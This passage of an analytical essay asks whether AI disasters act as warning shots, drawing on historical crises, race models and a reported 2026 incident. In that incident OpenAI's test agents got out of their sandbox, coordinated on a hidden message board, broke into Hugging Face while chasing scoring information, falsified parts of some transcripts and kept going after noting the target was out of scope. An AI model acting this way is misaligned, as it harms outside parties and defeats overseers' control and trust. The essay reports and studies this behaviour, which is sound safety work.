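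The Three Mile Island accident did not harm other countries. COVID-19 did, but countries disagreed about its cause and their interests diverged. China and the United States blamed each other for the virus, and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens. A severe AI accident could raise the same two problems. Investigators might not be able to tell whether the model, its operator or an attacker was at fault, and no international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical staff and diplomatic standing.

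The evidence for some of these conditions is stronger than for others. An existing institution clearly saved time after Chernobyl, but having one is not enough, since the World Health Organization had been preparing for pandemics for decades before COVID-19. Clear evidence of the cause seems helpful but not necessary, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. A solution doesn't have to be ready either, as DuPont's CFC substitutes were still years away.

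Political alignment is the hardest condition to test because people usually judge it afterwards, and once a treaty exists it is easy to find reasons why governments wanted one. In 1981, few people would have expected the Reagan administration to champion an environmental treaty.

The larger problem is that the sample is so small. The five conditions rest mainly on four cases, two with quick treaties and two without, and people chose them because they were famous and well documented. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, and at least 28 of those don't appear in the four cases. Irrelevant factors are also likely to match the outcomes by chance. If a factor with no influence has a one-half probability of being present in each case, it has a 1 in 16 chance of being present in both successes and absent from both failures. Among ten such factors, the chance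 that at least one matches perfectly is about 48%.

The sample also leaves out treaties that came before any disaster. In 1959 governments agreed to keep Antarctica free of military bases, and in 1967 they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The conditions are useful as a list of things to prepare, but they don't show how likely a particular event is to lead to an agreement.

### Responses that miss the danger

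A disaster may provoke a strong response against a technology that did not cause it. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering; it spread because farmers fed cattle on meat-and-bone meal. In 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that the disease had probably infected people. The first shipments of genetically modified soya reached Europe later that year. According to AI Impacts, the scandal contributed to the backlash against modified crops. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to remove modified food, and national bans added up to an unofficial moratorium across the European Union.

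Mad cow disease probably led Europeans to distrust the people who vouched for their food. That distrust was reasonable, but it was little evidence of whether genetically modified crops were dangerous. Germany's reaction to Fukushima had a more relevant basis, because Germany used the same technology that had failed. But an earthquake and tsunami had caused the accident, and German reactors faced no comparable threat from the sea.

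After an AI disaster, people might likewise ban a minor product because it was in the news. Policy entrepreneurs have many kinds of solutions ready, and the one that best fits the problem is no more likely than the others to be adopted when a policy window opens.

### The pessimistic case

In early 2021, Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It* with Yudkowsky, advised people in the effective altruism movement to get governments to deal sensibly with biological risks, as practice for AI. Looking back on COVID-19 in 2022, he judged that they had achieved almost nothing.

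Soares compared AI with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which should be easier to restrict because few scientists do it, taxpayers fund much of it, and no large industry depends on it. If governments would not restrict that research even after COVID-19, he thought, they were unlikely to restrict AI, which has enormous commercial backing and a danger that is harder to explain. Anyone who expects governments to do better after an AI warning needs a reason to think sensible advisers will have more influence by then.

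The record on virus research is less uniform than this suggests. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind, within months of a few embarrassing accidents at federal laboratories in which nobody died. It lifted the pause in 2017. After COVID-19 emerged, more than five years passed before a comparable step, when President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous experiments in May 2025. The delay after COVID-19 supports Soares's view that a huge disaster does not guarantee a prompt response, but the 2014 pause undermines the idea that governments are incapable of one.

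Yudkowsky gives a more general reason for pessimism, which he calls the law of continued failure. He argues that a massive and obvious failure is evidence of deep incompetence, which another shock won't correct. For example, a country that lets a nine-digit number serve as the password to each person's bank accounts and credit will not fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country competent enough to fix it would not have set things up that way.

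Yudkowsky's law is more convincing when people have failed at something they were already paying attention to than when they had been busy with other things, which is the situation Kingdon describes. California neglected earthquakes for decades before becoming good at preparing for them, and the US Congress failed for years to pass an oil-spill law before passing one. COVID-19 is a better example for Yudkowsky, since governments had clearly noticed it.

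One reply to Soares is that governments are large and can handle one problem well while bungling an easier one. They fixed most of the software that would have failed in the year 2000, helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991 and set up a system to track dangerous asteroids, all without waiting for a catastrophe. Soares's defenders answer that AI is harder than any of these problems, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever has. That may be true of controlling superintelligence permanently, but it is less obviously true of a first step such as a pause or compulsory testing.

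Soares may also have judged too early. Campaigners in other fields often expect to spend six to ten years on a major law. In one setback for pandemic policy, Congress dropped $30 billion for preparedness from a spending bill. This seems to have happened more because the lobby was too weak than because the government could not understand the danger.

Institutions created after one shock can also shape the response to later ones. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up a body in which experts from different plants inspected each other's work. After Chernobyl, it became the model for a worldwide association. The 2004 federal programme on wind damage copied the 1977 earthquake programme. Protections for people in medical experiments developed through a series of scandals. In 1964 the public learned that doctors had injected elderly patients in New York with cancer cells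 without their consent, and some hospitals set up review committees. After two more scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated, Congress passed a law in 1974 that led to compulsory review boards.

This is encouraging only if there is time for several shocks. Seven years passed between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and ten between the cancer-cell scandal and the law. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts much less time than that.

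### Whether a warning can slow a race

Rivals may recognise a danger and have a good policy available but still not adopt it because each fears losing to the other. Two recent models of the race to build advanced AI differ on what effect a warning would have in that situation.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025, considers two rivals who could each deploy AGI. Suppose that AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs I, it is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, each side loses D. The expected payoffs are then

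first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

other side: −(1 − π)D

Both sides suffer the catastrophe, so the same term appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a player compares them. This leaves πV − I, which doesn't depend on D.

For example, let V be 100, I be 10, π be 50% and D be 100. The expected payoff is 50 − 50 − 10 = −10 for going first and −50 for going second, so each side would rather go first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. If a disaster then convinces both sides that an AI catastrophe would be twice as bad, the payoffs fall to −60 and −100. Going first is still better by 40 points, so neither side slows down. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country can avoid war by holding back, so it has more reason to hold back when the war would be worse.

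A warning can even speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose each side thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. Raising D from 100 to 200 then increases the advantage of going first from 70 points to 90, because each side has more to fear from a careless rival winning.

Tan concludes that a warning will slow the race only if it leads to a change in the payoffs. One option is to make each company or country deposit a large sum, which it forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. To correct the payoffs fully, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. The other option is to share the prize. In Tan's first example, the loser would have to receive about 45% of it.

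Tan's conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the rival is about to deploy anyway. If the rival would wait, a player in the example gets −10 for going first and 0 for waiting too, so the player should wait. Doubling D lowers the payoff for going first to −60, which makes waiting even more attractive. The players are then in much the same position as Ann and Ben, who each needed confidence that the other would act. A public warning could give the players that confidence.

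The second is that a warning changes only how bad people think a catastrophe would be. A real accident might also convince them that one is more likely. If π fell from 50% to 25%, the advantage of going first would shrink from 40 points to 15, and it would disappear below 10%. This effect is small but not zero if the prize is enormous.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then safe. C is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of a safe victory.

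Suppose two equally capable states compete for a winner-take-all prize, and capability largely decides who wins. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, with no risk of catastrophe. If one breaks the pause, it raises its chance of winning to about 82% but creates a 12% risk of catastrophe. Under the model's formula, breaking the pause stops being worthwhile once C exceeds about 1.6.

Pausing while the other side races is much harder to justify. It cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% and the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%. A state should do it only if C exceeds about 8.9. The model therefore gives three results for equal rivals:

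| Cost of catastrophe (C) | What self-interest favours |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Racing, whatever the other side does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Doing whatever the other side does |
| Above 8.9 | Pausing, whatever the other side does |

A warning that raised both states' estimate of C from 1 to 2 would make a moratorium stable, but only if each state trusted the other to keep it. If the warning raised their estimate to 10, they would not need that trust. If the states are unequal, then at some values of C the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The thresholds fall when the winner has a smaller advantage over the loser, or when the outcome of the race is more uncertain. For example, if the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the lower threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8.

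The main disagreement is over whether one side's caution can reduce the danger. In Tan's basic model it can't, because someone will soon deploy AGI and it is equally risky whoever does. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on the winner's choice, so a careful state makes the world safer whenever it wins, and the harm from a catastrophe still affects its decision.

That assumption favors a moratorium. In their model, a state that pauses stays in the race and may still get superintelligence safely, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. A state that had to give up superintelligence altogether would need a stronger reason to agree. The model also treats the race as a single decision by two states and ends once one of them wins. The researchers expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain, and they acknowledge that leaders facing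 an election may not follow the national interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra.

The Montreal Protocol gives some support to Tan's point about payoffs. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country could no longer gain by letting others bear the cost of protecting the ozone layer. But no country expected to dominate the world by making CFCs, and a government that believes AI offers that chance will be harder to persuade with incentives.

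## How concern about AI has moved since 2022

Yudkowsky and Grace made their predictions before most people had used a capable AI system. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, implies that no event short of AGI will make it socially safe for everyone to treat the danger as urgent. Grace expected concern to build gradually, with some setbacks. The period since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is the first real test of both predictions.

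### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release, so many people could judge for themselves how well a computer held a conversation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused.

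Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roussel and colleagues note that hundreds of leading researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The statement contained no new evidence and committed its signatories to nothing in particular. But a researcher who had feared that her colleagues would laugh at talk of extinction could now point to a public list of eminent people who took it seriously, and she knew her colleagues had seen it too. The statement is probably the closest thing since 2022 to a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. It worked through its signatories' reputations, much as Grace thought the news of Hawking's worry did.

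In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They acknowledged that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on research and keep meeting, but did not commit to limiting AI development.

Governments then lost some of their interest in the danger. Britain had called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called the 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and India called the 2026 one the AI Impact Summit. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a similar shift in an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on in January. He thought that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that people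 had since turned to AI's opportunities and ignored many of its threats, although the real danger was now considerably closer.

Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, think expert statements, government actions and polls all point to rising concern. Their evidence includes the two statements from 2023 and another from October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. But a list of alarming statements can only get longer, so it would not show if most people had stopped paying attention for a time.

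### Who disclosed what in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. Copies of the models worked as agents on separate tasks. OpenAI had relaxed some of their usual safeguards, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, where they obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

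The public learned of this in stages. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company had told the police but did not know which model was behind the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as part of a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. At that point, a reader could easily have assumed that a criminal had deployed the agents.

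An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and called the incident unprecedented. The same break-in was now a story about a company that had lost control of its models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that no law required OpenAI to admit its models' role. Without that admission, people might still think of the attack as an unsolved crime.

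Further details took weeks to appear. Executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for more, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions at a media event. In late July OpenAI said that the more capable of the models involved was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Anthropic and Meta had given those models internet access, deliberately or by mistake, so the models had not escaped in the way OpenAI's had.

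OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which the company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Booth had found many people using the same phrase in July, within three days of OpenAI's admission.

OpenAI staff had seen earlier warnings. In late May, one team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and had reached the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed some of the gaps and testing resumed, but the people in charge of the response did not know how significant the messages were. An anonymous employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" and that staff always tried to patch them. These incidents closely resemble the near misses in the previous research, which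 people fixed or forgot because nothing terrible had followed. The July incident differed because it had a victim outside the company, and that victim had already gone public.

### What METR found

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and published their results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

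They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had also misunderstood the scoring. They already had answers that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, so the attack gained them nothing.

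The agents' willingness to continue is more worrying than their mistake. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

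METR's access was limited, and its investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the company's response to it. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material because there was so much of it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that it removed nothing else important without a note in the text. METR also acknowledges knowing that a damaging report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. One commenter on a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that America's transport safety board has after a crash, and lawmakers to consider requiring it.

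### Alarmed and sceptical readings

Many observers thought the incident confirmed old fears. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Congressman Ted Lieu wrote that the agents had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze" agents.

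The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) thinks such reactions repeat the industry's advertising. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, he argues that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that they followed a logical route to an outside server. He rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking". He also cites an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that put the responsibility on human decisions, and the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who worries that people who build and use these systems hide behind them when something goes wrong.

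Higgins is right that outsiders can't tell how strong OpenAI's safeguards were, because METR did not examine them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once did contract work for OpenAI, had said in July that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. If the barrier was weak, getting past it shows less about what the models can do.

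But Higgins also describes the agents as coordinating because OpenAI had instructed them to, whereas METR and OpenAI both report that the company meant these agents to work separately. A weak barrier also can't explain why agents carried on after noting that their target was out of bounds. It seems most likely that OpenAI's security was poor and that its models also behaved in a way that would be dangerous if they were more capable.

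Academics also disagreed about the wider danger. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood justifies. Peter Slattery, a researcher at MIT, found the fear of AI escaping human control somewhat credible but was unsure how feasible it was for AI to keep improving itself.

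### The warnings of September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, 2026), so his warning is hard to dismiss as a marketing stunt.

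Coxon's colleagues responded quickly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026) reports a flood of internal messages at the company. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and kept his job, which suggests that it had become fairly safe to voice this worry at Anthropic.

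Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he thought people would find easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and only one company seemed to be at fault. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

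His plan has three steps:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting. In a post the same day, Sam Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman later said that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk, whose company xAI competes with both of theirs, referred to his 2014 post comparing the dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons.

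The same events may have prompted Coxon, Amodei and Altman to speak, although this looks like one of Granovetter's chains, in which each person who acts brings in the next. Amodei probably did not write a long essay with a three-step plan in the four days after Coxon's post, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. Coxon may have affected when Amodei and Altman spoke more than what they believed.

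Amodei's critics object that he has too much to gain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a follow-up in which Amodei proposed principles for a federal law, including compulsory audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz supports many of the proposals but objects that Anthropic, while trying to set an example, is still racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

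### What the incident changed

The table separates the later developments that the July incident clearly caused from those that had other causes.

| Development in 2026 | Date | Role of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays training runs and tightens security | July–August | Main cause, although OpenAI also cites the abilities of its next model |
| Employees of several AI companies publish a letter on slowing down | 28 July | Unclear, since it came only a week after OpenAI's admission |
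| Coxon resigns | 8 September | Background; he blamed competition between companies |
| Amodei calls for a slower pace | 12 September | One of his two reasons |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 20 September–1 October | Indirect; another model's internet access prompted it |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | Direct cause |

OpenAI twice paused work on its models. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A second, broader pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Both pauses set the company back in a close race, but they were short, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

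California's lawsuit, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026), alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This is close to Higgins's view that humans were at fault, but California also demanded accountability. The incident could therefore have consequences even if people didn't believe in rogue AI.

Much of the concern predated the July incident. In June, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. The photograph accompanying Huo's article shows a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July, the same day the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The marchers could not have known about the break-in. California and New York had also passed their reporting laws before the incident.

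The employees' letter may have been under way too, since organising a letter across several rival companies takes time. As Reece (2026) quotes it, the letter says only that society "may need the option to buy time". Amodei adopted its title, *Pacing the Frontier*, for his own plan. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thought in August that many people were growing far more alarmed as further details of the incident came out. The incident probably made an existing demand more urgent and gave the people making that demand a common example.

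### What the polls can show

The best long series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited. Each survey covered about 5,000 to 11,000 adults. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It rose by 14 percentage points in the next eight months, to 52% in August 2023. It then hardly changed for nearly two years, at 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, although AI improved a great deal in that time.

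Polls about catastrophe and the speed of development are harder to compare, because pollsters have asked different questions. The July 2023 figures in the table come from a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation. Roussel and colleagues cite the other YouGov figure. The Quinnipiac figure appears in a comparison by Our World in Data, and AP-NORC published its result on 8 October 2026 in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

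| Poll of Americans | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concern that AI could cause human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | Whether AI could eventually threaten the human race | 76% said yes |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
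| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | Whether to slow down or speed up AI | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Quinnipiac's 73% is 30 points above YouGov's 43% from 2023, but close to the AI Policy Institute's 76% from the same year. The two 2023 polls differ by 33 points, so the apparent change in fear of extinction depends on which one is used for comparison. The YouGov question is the closer match, because people can believe that AI might "eventually" threaten humanity without being concerned about it. Some increase since 2023 therefore seems likely, but its size is hard to estimate from these polls.

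They can't show whether the July incident caused it, either. If concern had been rising by one point a month since January, it would have risen by three points between June and September without any incident. To measure the incident's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after it, and preferably more than once before, to establish the trend. Even then, a poll taken in late September would also pick up the effect of Coxon's and Amodei's warnings.

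AP-NORC found that majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast. This suggests that worry about AI has not yet become identified with one political camp, as Grace feared such worries could.

### Whether concern changed votes

A person can tell a pollster that she is "somewhat concerned" about human survival and never think about it again. Pollsters would learn more by asking what she would give up for slower AI development, or how AI ranks against the cost of living when she decides how to vote.

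On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about the data centres that AI companies rely on, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Worry about AI may have made some people readier to vote against a data centre, but we can't tell from the results how many. People have often rejected large industrial buildings near their homes for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

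Politicians responded more directly to the warnings. The day after Coxon's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But in early December, Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain. So far, concern about catastrophe has influenced what prominent people say more clearly than it has influenced national policy.

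### How the two predictions have fared

Yudkowsky was right that an alarming event would not settle the argument. AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and the company responsible for the agents called it a warning shot. Informed people still disagreed about what had happened, how much it mattered, and what to do. Sanders wanted a pause and a ban, while Amodei and Altman wanted to continue more slowly. By September it was widely acceptable to call AI dangerous, but there was no common knowledge that it was time to stop.

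His essay also anticipated one reason people would give for waiting, that AGI is too far away for anyone to do productive work on it now. Amodei makes a similar argument about the pause proposed in 2023. He thinks it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This may be a good reason, since he was rejecting a slowdown and not safety research, which his company was already doing. But anyone who accepts it has to notice when it stops being true, and Amodei did so only after AI had begun to speed up its own development.

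Yudkowsky was too pessimistic in thinking that fear of looking foolish would keep respectable people quiet until the signs were blatant. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading companies publicly compared the risk from AI to that of nuclear war, when by Amodei's account the models could not yet act coherently on their own. Few of them seem to have suffered much for it. At least among experts, that one public list of names did much to remove the fear of looking foolish, which he thought no signal could do.

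Grace's prediction fits the order of events better. The 2023 letter came before the extinction statement, and governments met at Bletchley five months after the statement. In 2026 employees asked for time to slow down before their employers did, and a researcher resigned before the head of his company called for a slower pace. At each step, a few people made it easier for others to speak, or at least did not wait for everyone to agree. She was also right that the evidence and the conversation would develop before AGI.

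Her account fits the pace of change less well. The Pew series rose suddenly and then stayed flat, rather than climbing gradually. Governments' attention seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2025. The largest changes followed the release of ChatGPT and the Hugging Face incident, so conspicuous public events may matter more than the quiet exchanges between friends and colleagues that she describes. Because her account allows for setbacks, it is also hard to say what evidence would have counted against it.

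Her more important claim, that people usually manage to respond to a danger without a fire alarm, is still unsettled. Two short pauses, a promise of outside evaluators and a lawsuit are a response, but a small one if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months.

Whether Yudkowsky or Grace was closer to right also depends on when AGI arrives. If Jensen Huang was right to announce its arrival in September 2026, the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown only around the time it appeared, roughly as late as Yudkowsky feared. If AGI is still several years away, they spoke well before it, and the slow process Grace describes has time to produce a stronger response.

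## Alarms agreed in advance

Grace thinks people could build something like a fire alarm for AI, deciding in advance what sets it off and what people must do when it rings. She recommends choosing measurable benchmarks early, before caution becomes embarrassing, and getting respected institutions to agree on what to do when AI reaches those benchmarks. People would then publicise how far AI is from reaching them. She half-jokingly imagines sirens sounding from every building when developers get to GPT-7, and continuing until the responsible authorities have checked that it is safe.

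A person can also make such an agreement with herself. Grace suggests that people state beforehand what would make them act, so that they at least notice if their standards slip when the time comes.

### What a trigger has to settle

A usable trigger needs a measurable condition and a stated response. "We will stop if AI becomes dangerous" does not work as an agreed trigger, because people can argue indefinitely about whether AI has become dangerous. People also have to settle who measures the condition, who can enforce the response and who may waive it.

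Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, contains a trigger for AI that automates AI research. The table compares this trigger with a typical fire alarm in a university hall.

| | Fire alarm | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Smoke reaches a set density | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research |
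| Who measures | A detector | Company staff, with the final judgement left to the chief executive and a designated safety officer |
| Response | Everyone leaves | Stronger security, monitoring and review, with delays only in some circumstances |
| Who can enforce it | University police, fire brigade | The company's own leadership and board |
| Who may change it | Officials outside the building | The board, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company |

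The condition about doubling is hard to measure. Suppose that in a normal year more hardware triples the effective computing power behind AI and better algorithms triple it again, for a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would mean two years of growth in one year, or an 81-fold increase. Staff would then have to judge whether automated research plausibly caused much of the difference.

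Enforcement is the weakest part. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic meets such requirements with documents separate from its voluntary policy. If it ignored that policy, employees could report the breach internally and outsiders could complain, but nobody outside the company could order it to comply.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

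The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much it matters whether a group knows where a danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they had groups of ten students play a game for real money. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount.

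Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and most of them reached it. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely, and their cooperation collapsed. Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain for some groups, anywhere from €10 to €20, but this made little difference.

The payoffs explain these results. Suppose the threshold is 150 and a player expects the other nine to contribute 135 chips. If she adds her share of 15, she pays €6. If she holds back one of the expensive chips, she saves €1 but loses €15, so she contributes in full.

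When the threshold is unknown, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Each chip also pays every player €0.05, so a player who buys one for €1 gets back €0.20. The ten players together get back €2, so the group would gain from every extra chip even though the player who buys it loses money.

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found such a dividing line. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide.

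Mengesha thinks AI companies face the same problem, because they disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and can't tell how their rivals would respond to that risk. If the experiments are a good guide, research on which AI abilities would make a catastrophe possible may do more for cooperation than research on how bad the catastrophe would be.

When nobody can find the real danger point, an agreed one can partly replace it, as long as there is a penalty for crossing it. The players facing an unknown threshold could agree to contribute all 200 chips and fine anyone who fell short. Since an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20, a fine of more than €0.80 for each missing chip would make the chip worth buying. Without the fine, the agreement would give a selfish player no new reason to contribute.

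The students played a short game for small sums. Governments and companies can watch each other for years and renegotiate, which should make cooperation easier. But they also stand to gain far more by defecting than a student who saves €1.

### Choosing the threshold

Even when everyone accepts the idea of a trigger, somebody has to decide how sensitive to make it. In an invented example, a regulator tests each new AI model for dangerous abilities, scores it from 0 to 100, and pauses the release of any model that reaches a threshold. Ten in every 100 models are dangerous. If the test misses one, the warning comes only after people have started using the model.

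| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Safe models paused | Late warnings per 100 models | Needless pauses per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 40% | 0.5 | 36 |
| 60 | 80% | 15% | 2 | 13.5 |
| 80 | 50% | 3% | 5 | 2.7 |

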